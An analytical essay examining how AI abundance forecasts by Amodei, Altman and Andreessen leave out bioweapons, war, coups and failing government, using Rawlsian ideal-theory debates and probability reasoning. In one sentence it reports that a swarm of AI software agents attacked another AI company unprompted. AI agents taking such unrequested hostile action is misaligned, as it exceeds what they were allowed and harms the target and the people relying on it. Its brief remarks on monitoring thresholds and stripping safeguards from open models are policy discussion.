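# Misuse, War and Failing Government in Visions of AI Abundance

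## What the visions promise and what it means to set a danger aside

An abundance vision is a public forecast that advanced artificial intelligence will make health, goods and knowledge far more plentiful within years or decades. The best-known examples are by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm (2023), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (2024), and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI (2025). Four dangers could destroy much of what these visions promise or keep it from arriving: attacks with biological weapons, war between great powers, coups, and governments too weak to carry out their decisions. Few people who write such visions deny these dangers, but most leave them out of their estimate of the benefits or leave them for somebody else to deal with.

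### The promises

The most detailed promise concerns medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He starts from the claim that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, made perhaps once a year. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that most new treatments would follow from them.

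The visions usually describe economic growth in more general terms. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), forecasts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The forecast rests on the idea that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

The promise to poor countries is that they will catch up. Amodei expects perhaps half of the AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, though he calls this a goal and not what happens by default. At that rate, ignoring population growth, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at about $2,000, would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten.

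Amodei's forecasts assume what he calls powerful AI, a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The 5 to 10 years in his forecasts start when such a system exists.

The visions also assume that peace, law and working government will last through those 5 to 10 years, which is the stability assumption. Laboratories must stay open, ships must sail, and health ministries must pay their nurses. Some visions state this assumption, but many do not.

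### Leaving a matter open, or assuming that it goes well

Every forecast leaves things out, so omission alone is a weak complaint. The relevant distinction is between abstraction and idealisation, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill (1989) drew in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* while discussing justice for poor women in poor economies. Abstraction means detaching some claims from others. Someone who abstracts from a feature makes claims that hold whether or not it is present, whereas someone who idealises makes claims that depend on its presence, and where it is absent "the reasoning simply does not apply."

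Her examples of idealisation include people with perfect information and coherent preferences, and states that are fully sovereign and independent of one another. No actual person or state fits these descriptions. She objects above all to idealisation that passes for abstraction, because the resulting theory appears to cover everyone but excludes those who do not match the ideal. One example is *A Theory of Justice*, in which the American philosopher John Rawls lets the imagined people who choose the principles of justice act as heads of families. This assumes that some family arrangement already lets one member fairly represent the others, which is the question a theory of justice between men and women has to answer. In a later version of the argument, *Justice, gender and international boundaries*, O'Neill (1993) accepts that abstraction is unavoidable and places the fault in "reliance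 on fictitious premisses".

*Machines of Loving Grace* makes claims of both kinds. Amodei observes that a malaria vaccine given once is easier to distribute than a treatment that patients need at every infection. This claim abstracts from war, since one visit is easier to make than five whether or not there is fighting. But his estimate that half of the health benefits will reach the poorest countries depends on somebody making the visits, and if militias close the roads for ten years, the people who live there will not get those benefits. A reader can tell the two kinds of claim apart by supposing that the omitted matter went badly and asking whether the claim would still hold.

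Political philosophers have argued for decades about a deliberate idealisation that looks much like the stability assumption. Rawls divided his work into ideal and non-ideal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, in ideal theory he assumes that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles chosen, which rules out crime and aggressive war. He also assumes reasonably favourable conditions, so that no nation is struggling with famine or state failure. Together these assumptions exclude all four dangers, because a bioweapon attack and a coup are breaches of law by individuals, a war of conquest is a breach by a state, and a failing government is an unfavourable condition.

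Rawls started with ideal theory because he thought it gives a systematic understanding of how to reform the actual world and defines the best that people can hope for. He put off asking how the international community should treat failed and aggressive states until he had worked out that theory.

The philosopher Charles Mills attacked this procedure in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He argued that ideal theory draws attention away from the oppression that shapes actual societies, and that this distortion serves those whom existing arrangements already favour. He wanted philosophers to begin with the injustices that people face. Applied to AI, his objection would be that a forecast which assumes a working state describes the prospects of people who already have one and presents them as everyone's.

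Taiwo (2022) defends ideal theory against Mills by arguing that a theory does not by itself make claims about the actual world, so many of the supposed faults lie elsewhere, presumably in how people apply it. *The Value of Ideal Theory* distinguishes ideal theory as a method of reasoning from assumptions that do not match the world from ideal theory as an account of what perfectly just institutions would be. The chapter defends both within limits. For instance, assuming strict compliance helps to separate questions about distributing goods from questions about punishment.

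These defences help the abundance visions less than they help Rawls. He asked what justice requires, and crime does not refute an answer to that question. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so it is wrong if a war stops the vaccine from arriving. Taiwo's reply protects a theory that makes no claims about the world, but a forecast of "5 to 10 years" does make one. A writer can still use the defence by openly assuming peace to isolate what AI adds to research, or by dropping the dates and presenting the vision as something to aim at.

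### Four ways of setting a danger aside

To set a danger aside is to leave it out of the estimate of a benefit, whether or not the author admits the danger exists. Authors do it in four ways and often combine them.

Amodei sketches what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right". Limiting the scope this way is not dishonest as long as the condition accompanies the figures. But a headline can easily repeat the promise of a century of medical progress in a decade and leave out the "if".

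A vision can also set a danger aside by leaving it to another document, or to another actor such as a government. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". This second essay, which Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January 2026, covers the risks. This division works only if somebody later considers the two essays together and revises the estimate of the benefits.

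One way to set a danger aside is by order, with the benefits first and peace afterwards. Amodei opens his discussion of peace and government with "Suppose that everything in the first three sections goes well", and those sections cover physical health, mental health and poverty. He has some grounds for this order, since he thinks that better health and higher incomes tend, loosely, to promote democracy. But if clinics and growth depend on peace, the early sections already assume the peace that he discusses only later. Rawls also put the favourable case first, but he was ordering his inquiry and never claimed that just societies would arrive before aggression ended.

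Dismissal is the bluntest of the four ways to set a danger aside. On the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen calls the spread of AI a moral obligation and says the public debate is full of hysterical fear. He rejects four common worries outright but accepts a fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces the passage. The critical reply *Why AI may not save the world* quotes his answer to this worry, that "we have laws on the books to criminalize most of the bad things".

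This is a testable claim about the world, unlike a limit of scope. It is most plausible for ordinary crime in a country with competent police, but close to circular for the gravest cases. Coups are already illegal, and the people who succeed at one take control of the courts. A failing government also becomes less able to enforce its laws.

### The case for the practice

A conditional forecast is a claim about what will follow if certain conditions hold. It can be honest and useful without estimating how likely those conditions are. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will carry without predicting that nobody will bomb it. Amodei's central question is also conditional. He asks how much additional intelligence speeds up a task once other limits, such as the growth rate of cells or the length of a trial, start to constrain progress. To answer this, he has to assume that most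 of the world stays the same, and stopping at each step to discuss invasion would make the answer worse.

He also argues on practical grounds that fear motivates people but "we need hope as well", and that a concrete picture gives rivals something to "rise above their squabbles" for. If he is right, the vision could make its own condition more likely to hold, because governments that see how much they stand to share have more reason not to fight. He offers no evidence that visions work this way, and rivals might instead fight over so large a prize. Still, this is a reasonable argument for publishing a goal, though not for treating it as an expected outcome.

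A little probability shows what is missing. Let B be a benefit and C the condition that peace, law and government hold. Then

P(B) = P(B | C) × P(C) + P(B | not C) × P(not C).

The conditional forecast gives only P(B | C), the chance of the benefit if stability holds. A patient or a finance minister wants P(B), which also depends on how likely stability is and how likely the benefit is without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stability has a 70 percent chance of lasting and that two cures each have an 80 percent chance of reaching a country if it lasts. The cures look identical in a vision that assumes stability. But if stability fails, one has a 10 percent chance of reaching the country and the other, which is more robust, has a 60 percent chance. Their overall chances are therefore 59 percent and 74 percent.

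Setting aside the risk of war matters more in a forecast about powerful AI than in an ordinary growth forecast. Few projections of a country's growth include a term for nuclear war, and nobody calls them evasive, but in most of them the source of growth does not also change the risk of war. Powerful AI may well change it. Amodei himself sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy as it favours health, because it can help either side in a conflict. The arrival of powerful AI could therefore raise P(B | C) and lower P(C) at once, and an author who reports only the rise leaves out part of the technology's effect.

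### Following a benefit to the household

The least familiar of these quantities is P(B | not C), the chance that a benefit arrives even though stability has failed. To get a rough sense of it, one can list the steps between a discovery and the person meant to benefit, and ask whether each step needs peace, law or a working state. The single-dose malaria vaccine is a convenient example.

| Step | What has to happen | What it needs |
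|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers and AI systems find a candidate and test it in cells and animals | Peace and electricity where the laboratories and data centres stand |
| Trial | Volunteers take the vaccine and a regulator judges the results | Law, a competent regulator, safe trial sites |
| Manufacture | Factories produce doses year after year | Trade in materials, enforceable contracts, peace for as long as production runs |
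| Delivery | Health workers bring doses to every district | Safe roads, paid staff and honest officials in the patient's country |
| Use | A family accepts the dose | A clinic within reach and trust in whoever runs it |

Where a war happens matters as much as which step it affects. A civil war in the patient's country can ruin delivery without affecting discovery, while a war between the countries that make chips and medicines damages the steps at the top of the table. Timing also matters, because a published discovery survives a later war but a factory has to keep running.

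Amodei's remarks bear on several rows. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can pass quickly. As an example, he says the COVID mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months. Better drugs therefore shorten this step, but somebody still has to judge them. On delivery, he says that medicines, "once developed", are generally deployed and used, but he also grants that many existing treatments have never reached the whole world and that plans for poor countries must reckon with corruption and weak institutions. His claim that medicines generally get used fits countries with functioning health systems, but not much of the rest of the world.

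Some benefits can reach people without all the institutions that others need. Amodei notes that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa via markets, without a philanthropic campaign. He also suggests releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry a disease, which would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of visits. That would remove most of the need for clinics, but some authority would still have to be able to permit the release.

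Amodei attributes 10 points of the dream scenario's 20 percent annual growth to the natural spread of technology and 10 to better economic decisions made with AI. The second 10 points depend on finance ministries and central banks, so they require governments that are willing and able to act on AI's advice. Without such governments, his split implies growth of at most 10 percent a year, and a $2,000 income would reach about $5,200 after ten years instead of $12,400.

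## Dario Amodei: benefits in one essay, dangers in others

Five of the essays that Dario Amodei published between October 2024 and November 2026 deal with what powerful AI will do to the world. The first describes the benefits, and the other four are mostly about the dangers and how companies and governments should contain them. During 2026 he went from calling any substantial slowdown untenable to asking the whole industry to slow down, but his forecast for medicine barely changed.

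### How the 2024 argument works

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and asks what happens in the years after that. He thinks it is wrong to expect a superior intelligence to transform the world within days. He also disagrees that scarce data and social habits limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little.

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between them. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output that one more unit brings while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei treats intelligence the same way, and guesses at five things that limit what it can do. The last column of the table below adds how war or state collapse would affect each one.

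| Limiting factor | Amodei's explanation | Effect of war or state collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Cells grow as before, but equipment arrives late or never |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Trials lose their patients and the measurements stop |
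| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system even a far better mind can predict only slightly further ahead | None directly, though the outbreak of a war may be just as hard to predict |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments block things that would work technically | Some rules disappear, along with the institutions that made results trustworthy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip holds only so many transistors | None |

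He thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. A tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small and looked unpromising at first, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Because most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

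He bases his estimate of a tenfold acceleration on this. He doesn't go as high as a hundredfold because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time and rarely work on the first attempt. The reasoning is plausible but rests on a handful of cases, and discoveries often look overdue only in hindsight.

### Where war would fit

The five factors do not include war or state collapse. Human constraints come closest, since they include the behaviour of governments. But Amodei's examples are legal requirements on clinical trials, and nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, whose impact he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has reduced. These are problems of orderly countries with too many rules, and a faster approval process would not solve the problem of militias controlling a country's roads.

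War also differs from the other limits. Amodei expects those, except physical laws, to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. AI might, for example, develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. In a war, both sides may have AI, and each would use it to tighten the other's limits by sabotaging power stations or cutting off chip supplies. More intelligence would then not reliably lead to more medicine. This follows from Amodei's remark that AI can help either side in a conflict, but he does not apply the remark to laboratories.

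His framework could easily accommodate war if he let the other factors shrink as well as grow. The air force in his example might run out of planes because an enemy shot them down.

The compressed timetable also changes the effect of an interruption. Suppose AI makes biology ten times faster, and a war then closes the main laboratories for two years. The world loses what would have been twenty years of progress at the ordinary pace of science. If the laboratories reopen undamaged, patients wait two years longer than forecast. But if the war has destroyed the data centres, the tenfold pace is lost too, and the remaining progress may again take decades. One advantage of a short timetable is that it requires fewer years of peace.

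It is not quite clear how much of this the condition "if everything goes right" covers. That wording appears at the start of the essay, but near the end Amodei describes his vision as plausible "if everything goes right with AI", which is narrower. A war over territory that had nothing to do with AI would violate the first condition but arguably not the second. He also calls his claims predictions and says he means them "earnestly and sincerely", so someone who read only the biology section could easily take them as unconditional.

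### Peace comes fourth

Amodei takes up peace only in the fourth section of his 2024 essay, as a problem that remains after the cures have arrived. In the fifth and last section, on work and meaning, he supposes that peace and government have gone well too, and that liberal democracy has become dominant.

Amodei warns that some of his forecasts depend on later sections. In the section on biology, he writes that whether the world eradicates infectious diseases depends on poverty and inequality, which he discusses two sections later. In the section on poverty, he worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could become an underclass, and he refers to the next section for the possible harm to democracy. He gives no such warning about war. The section on poverty considers corruption and weak institutions but not fighting, and nothing in the section on peace would lead a reader to lower the earlier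 estimates.

Amodei treats peace partly as a result of the benefits. He argues that better mental health, well-being and education should strengthen democracy, because all three are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders. Under his entente strategy, a coalition of democracies shares AI's benefits with countries that support it, so the benefits must come before peace. But he also gives evidence against relying on this. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them. Twenty years ago, American policymakers believed that trade would liberalise China, and many people expected the internet to weaken dictators. Since the benefits also depend on peace, a failure of either can undermine the other.

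Amodei's confidence falls as the essay goes on. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, but calls himself an informed amateur in economic development. He is less sure that AI can produce growth in poor countries than that it can invent new technologies, because an economy involves so many human constraints. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about that growth. His ideas for government include more impartial courts and an AI that helps citizens get the public services they are entitled to, though he says these ideas "may be unrealistically utopian".

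He is most pessimistic about peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason for AI to favour them and some reason to fear the opposite, since it should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He is more hopeful only when he assumes that democracies already control the most powerful AI. They might then supply uncensored information and advice to people under repressive governments, and AI could favour democracy everywhere.

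Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Several of his other forecasts depend on this outcome, the one he is least sure about, and a forecast cannot be more likely than a condition it requires. His doubt does not mean that he expects war to close the laboratories, which can work without a worldwide triumph of democracy.

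### The missing bioweapons

*Machines of Loving Grace* does not mention biological weapons, bioterrorism or engineered diseases under any name, in its main text or its 29 footnotes. The closest it comes is the word "natural" in Amodei's prediction of reliable prevention and treatment for nearly all "natural" infectious disease. A footnote explains "nearly all" by pointing to drug-resistant strains that evolve in hospitals, but he never explains "natural". Because the prediction covers only natural disease, it could come true in full even if people died in an engineered epidemic.

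Amodei evidently omitted the subject because he thought it belonged somewhere else. In January 2026 he recalled that his company had started talking about biological risks from AI in 2023, a year before the essay on benefits, and had argued about them with sceptics at the time. The omission may be partly because, as the opening of the 2024 essay explains, he and Anthropic had talked so much about risks that people took him for a pessimist, and he wanted to correct that impression.

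### The essays of 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published fifteen months after the essay on benefits, uses the same device in reverse. Amodei begins with AI systems that turn against people. He then supposes that problem solved and considers terrorists who use AI, followed by governments and companies that use it to seize power. Before discussing the economy, he sets these security risks aside or assumes that somebody has solved them. He returns to the benefits only in the last section, where he writes that if we address all the risks described so far, we will likely get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade.

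Amodei takes the dangers one at a time, but he points out near the end that they affect one another. An overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state, and democracies could use the weapons that defend them against dictators on their own citizens. Mass unemployment and extreme wealth might force societies to face the other dangers amid public anger "and perhaps even civil unrest". That last possibility matters a good deal for his forecast of benefits, because the same technology would cause both the unemployment and the growth. He expects AI to displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Fortune observed that headlines about the essay focused on this prediction.

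Amodei describes the odds only in words. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He also sees a serious risk, over a few years, of a major biological attack that could cause millions of casualties. Those could well be the same years the cures are due, but he never combines the two judgements into one estimate of what a patient can expect.

In June 2026 Amodei covered benefits and dangers in a single essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though still in separate sections. He proposes that governments test the most powerful AI models and block those that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities do with aeroplanes. He worries, however, that regulators will be too slow to approve the medicines that AI helps to develop. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, and he writes that without reform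 AI will "simply jam or overload" it. He suggests that agencies prepare to accept computer simulation in place of some animal tests and find faster ways to approve treatments that work unusually well.

By September he had become more alarmed. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes that AI companies improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company as a first step. He still opens the essay with the benefits. He believes AI could "cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", make growth much faster and bring a renaissance of democracy.

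In November, Amodei (2026) published the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. He recalls that soon after joining the field in 2014, he understood that the benefits would be "at least as incredible as I imagined" and would come with serious risks.

### Did the forecast change?

| Essay | Disease | Growth and poverty | Democracy and peace |
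|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | 20 percent annual growth in developing countries as a "dream scenario" | No strong reason to expect AI to favour them |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A century of progress in a decade, if we address the risks | Sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible" | Democracies need AI to resist autocracies, but could also misuse it |
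| Amodei, June 2026 | AI's biggest humanitarian benefits, probably, with no date | Possibly "extremely rapid and robust" growth, with severe inequality | Firmer guarantees of liberty than ever before, if we react quickly |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years | Greatly accelerated growth | AI could bring a renaissance of democracy and freedom |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Benefits at least as great as he once imagined | Poverty reduction among the benefits | Authoritarian states must not build AI first |

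Amodei's timeline for progress against disease has hardly changed. In 2024 he asked readers to imagine the whole list of medical advances achieved "7-12 years from now", or between late 2031 and late 2036, which he called consistent with an aggressive timeline for AI. Five to ten years from September 2026 is the same period, to within a month.

The agreement is closer than his other statements would suggest. In 2024 Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from when powerful AI arrives, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present. Three months earlier, he had written that powerful AI was likely if trends continued for another year or two. Adding 5 to 10 years to that gives roughly 2032 to 2038. By September he may have thought AI was moving faster, since he writes that it had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer.

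But in the same essay Amodei asks for a slowdown, which he hopes might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That should delay the cures too, unless existing models are good enough to find them. A delay of one or two years fits within his five-year range, so he has not contradicted himself, but he does not say what patients might lose because of the slowdown.

Approval times are harder to reconcile with the dates. If approval takes seven to eight years, only drug candidates that enter the system within two or three years of September 2026 will come out before the ten-year period ends. In 2024 Amodei was less concerned about this because he expected drugs with large effects to need only about a year from start to finish. He still expects such drugs to move faster. But the June essay makes much of the benefit depend on whether governments reform their agencies,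 and the September forecast gives the dates without that condition. That condition is the closest he comes to lowering his forecast to account for weak government, and it covers only slow agencies in rich countries, not health ministries that have stopped functioning.

Amodei has dropped some of the qualifications he once attached to his claims about growth and democracy. The 20 percent figure was originally a dream scenario for developing countries, and the 10 percent came from the growth of several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. In January 2026 he cited both figures as a possible rate of growth in general. The "renaissance" of democracy also appeared in 2024, but in a sentence that began "If all of this really does happen". In September he listed it beside the cures as something AI could bring. The word "could" allows for failure, but a reader would not guess from this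 sentence that he had once thought AI might well favour autocrats.

None of these forecasts is reduced to account for the dangers. Neither the January nor the June essay includes a lower figure in case of an attack, a war or a coup. In September, the claim about diseases appears in the opening paragraph and the risks in the next, but the claim isn't adjusted for them.

One of the reasons Amodei gives in the 2024 essay for usually talking about risks could explain this. He argues that market forces drive the technology, so many of its benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything", while people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. He therefore concentrates on the risks and expects the benefits to follow if that work succeeds. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on but a poor way to estimate the benefits, because an estimate needs a probability that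 the risks derail everything, a possibility he mentions only in passing.

### Critics and replies

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. Quartz wrote that the January essay also reads as "a positioning statement", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentions that his company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for slower progress. A commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, and warning that his own product might help terrorists would be unlikely to help sell it. But readers still have reason to check whether he presents the benefits together with the conditions they depend on.

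In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects to the substance of Amodei's writing. He finds it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential and the idea that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job. He writes that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". In thezvi's view, Amodei has to hold this position because nothing else would justify building the technology at the frontier while warning about it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with present-day systems, but he doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones.

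If competent work were enough to secure the benefits of AI, one essay could describe the benefits and another the work without misleading anybody. But if the outcome is in real doubt, a reader who sees only the benefits or only the dangers gets a wrong idea of what to expect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for instance, opened its report on the January essay with the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage.

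Amodei's defenders can reply that he meant the essays to be read together, and the texts mostly support this. The 2024 essay begins with the risks, which Amodei calls the only thing standing between us and a fundamentally positive future. In January he presented the new essay as a counterpart to the old one, and in September he linked to both in his first two paragraphs. The newsletter writer quoted above took the January essay the same way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi describes it as the follow-up that covers the dangers and finds it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

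The reply shows that Amodei didn't hide the dangers, but it doesn't supply the missing estimate, because the two essays share no common scale. Across the two, he says that the cures will probably come if we address the risks, that our odds of doing so are good, and that a terrible attack is a serious possibility. He doesn't say how much the possibility of an attack should lower our expectation of the cures, so readers have to estimate that themselves, though they know less about AI than he does.

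In November Amodei gave what amounts to a reason for not supplying a number. He writes that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He therefore thinks it is fundamentally wrong to imagine, as people sometimes do, that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This is a fair objection to quoting one fixed probability of doom, but a forecaster could still give two estimates, one for good choices and one for bad. And most people who hope for a cure have no say in what AI companies and governments choose, so to them those choices are facts about the world.

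His argument also works better for some dangers than for others. A company can make it harder to use its model to build a biological weapon, an example Amodei gives. A company has much less influence over whether two great powers go to war or whether a poor country's government can pay its nurses.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports the first responses to Amodei's call for a slowdown: the heads of rival companies supported it, President Trump rejected it, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concluded that a slowdown probably would not happen. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded.

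## Altman, Hassabis and Andreessen: dangers left to governments, law and adaptation

Amodei wrote separate essays on the dangers, but Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, usually mention them briefly and say that someone or something else will deal with them. Altman has relied on cheap computing power, society's ability to adapt and, increasingly, international institutions. Hassabis leaves it to politics to share out the benefits, while Andreessen trusts existing law and AI-assisted defence. Their forecasts therefore depend on how well these work. By December 2026 the American federal government had left most of the job of dealing with the dangers to the AI companies.

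### Altman on taxes, chips and surveillance

Altman's concern in 2021 was inequality. He forecast that software would do more and more of people's work and make goods much cheaper. Lifeboat Foundation's *Moore's Law for Everything* reproduces the opening of his essay, in which he warns that most people will end up worse off "if public policy doesn't adapt accordingly". He wanted the state to tax companies and land and pay out the proceeds, and he estimated that every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. This plan needs a tax authority strong enough to collect from the richest companies.

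*Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early statement from his company, OpenAI, also sets the promise of abundance alongside a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024), quoted in Fast Company Middle East, promises "shared prosperity to a degree that seems unimaginable today", which could begin in "a few thousand days". But Altman adds that without enough infrastructure, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) also quotes his remedy of making computing power cheap and abundant with more energy and chips. Preventing these wars would therefore fall to the people who build data centres, including Altman himself.

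He has a point, because a country that can buy all the AI it wants has less reason to seize another's. But governments also want to be ahead of their rivals, and building more data centres can't put every country ahead. Altman himself had described such a contest two months earlier. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian states would use it to "cement and expand their power", and that there was "no third option". If countries are competing for the lead, a building boom might even frighten the side that is falling behind.

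Cheap AI also has a drawback that Altman does not discuss. In *Three Observations* (2025), he imagines a world "where we cure all diseases" and estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. The price falls just as fast for someone who wants help with a pathogen, so making AI abundant to prevent wars over it also makes misuse cheaper. A company can make its own model refuse such requests, but Altman also expects that developers will have to release more of their systems openly, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards.

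Altman justifies this openness by arguing that AI should increasingly empower individuals, because "the other likely path" he sees is that authoritarian governments use it to control people through mass surveillance. In *Altman blog on post-AGI world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant objects that Altman never explains how a world where everyone has such a system would stay stable. The participant adds that every way he can see to stabilise it looks "incredibly authoritarian". This goes too far, since vaccines and secure software also limit the damage one person can do, and neither requires a police state. But somebody has to pay for them and put them in place, and Altman doesn't say who in this essay.

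### How far adaptation can go

*The Gentle Singularity*, also from 2025, contains the stability assumption in a parenthesis. Altman writes that "we can theoretically have anything else" with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)". He does not mention war or biological weapons. His plan is to solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

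Altman leaves the remaining problems to adaptation. He grants that "some things will go really wrong" but expects people to learn quickly, because society is resilient and creative. One of his examples is people moving into new jobs after the industrial revolution. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi complains that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is "for everything to be not fine".

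A year later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The example supports their view that a dangerous technology can become tolerable, but that adaptation required police to enforce the traffic laws and thousands of accidents from which engineers and lawmakers could learn. Each crash killed a few people and left the country able to study it. An engineered epidemic might kill millions the first time, and a successful coup might abolish the parliament and courts that would have learned from it.

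They also cite electricity, which spread to rural America and helped lengthen the average life by about 23 years by the end of the twentieth century. They grant that its benefits reached people unevenly and that AI's benefits will not spread automatically either. But they do not mention that most American farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending money for rural power lines in the 1930s. Those households benefited because the state could organise and pay for it.

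Adaptation also takes time. Altman (2026) acknowledges this in *Our principles*, where he writes that society and technology have to develop together. But he also imagines ten years' worth of research being done in one. At that pace, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would face twenty years' worth of new research before the law took effect.

### Altman's institutions of 2026

Altman became more specific in 2026 about the dangers and who should handle them. In his April statement of OpenAI's principles, he still promises "universal prosperity" but also warns that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone," he writes, and he calls for a society-wide defence that would work against any pathogen. He commits money from OpenAI's foundation to such work in general, and says the company may sometimes have to trade some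 of its users' freedom for resilience.

He did not say what governments should contribute to this defence. A 13-page OpenAI paper of the same month, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, was mainly about the economy and included proposals on taxes and the length of the working day. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, reports that critics called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

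In June, Altman and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they wanted to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. It would have to be far stronger than the tax authority of 2021, because it would need to restrain governments as well as companies. Altman and Pachocki concede that commercial and national competition is "hard to escape", but they do not explain why rival powers would accept such a body.

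In October Altman described three possible outcomes to his employees, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* gives the details. Governments could create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman seemed to prefer. The leading laboratories could merge their work in an organisation modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Or, in the outcome Altman called terrible, a single company could use self-improving AI to gain such an advantage that it would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He had already warned in a September post, mentioned in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), that power could become concentrated in one person or company.

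OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the latest of these texts, appeared on 30 November 2026. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still expect AI to speed up science and help find treatments for diseases, but they also propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman writes that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

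These limits would do more against loss of control than against misuse. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how much they would help a terrorist, for instance if one developer removed dangerous virology from the training data. The company also wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. Monitoring would help catch misuse on the company's own servers, but not misuse of a stolen copy. The essay also calls for standards that "minimize opportunities for misuse by third parties", but doesn't describe any.

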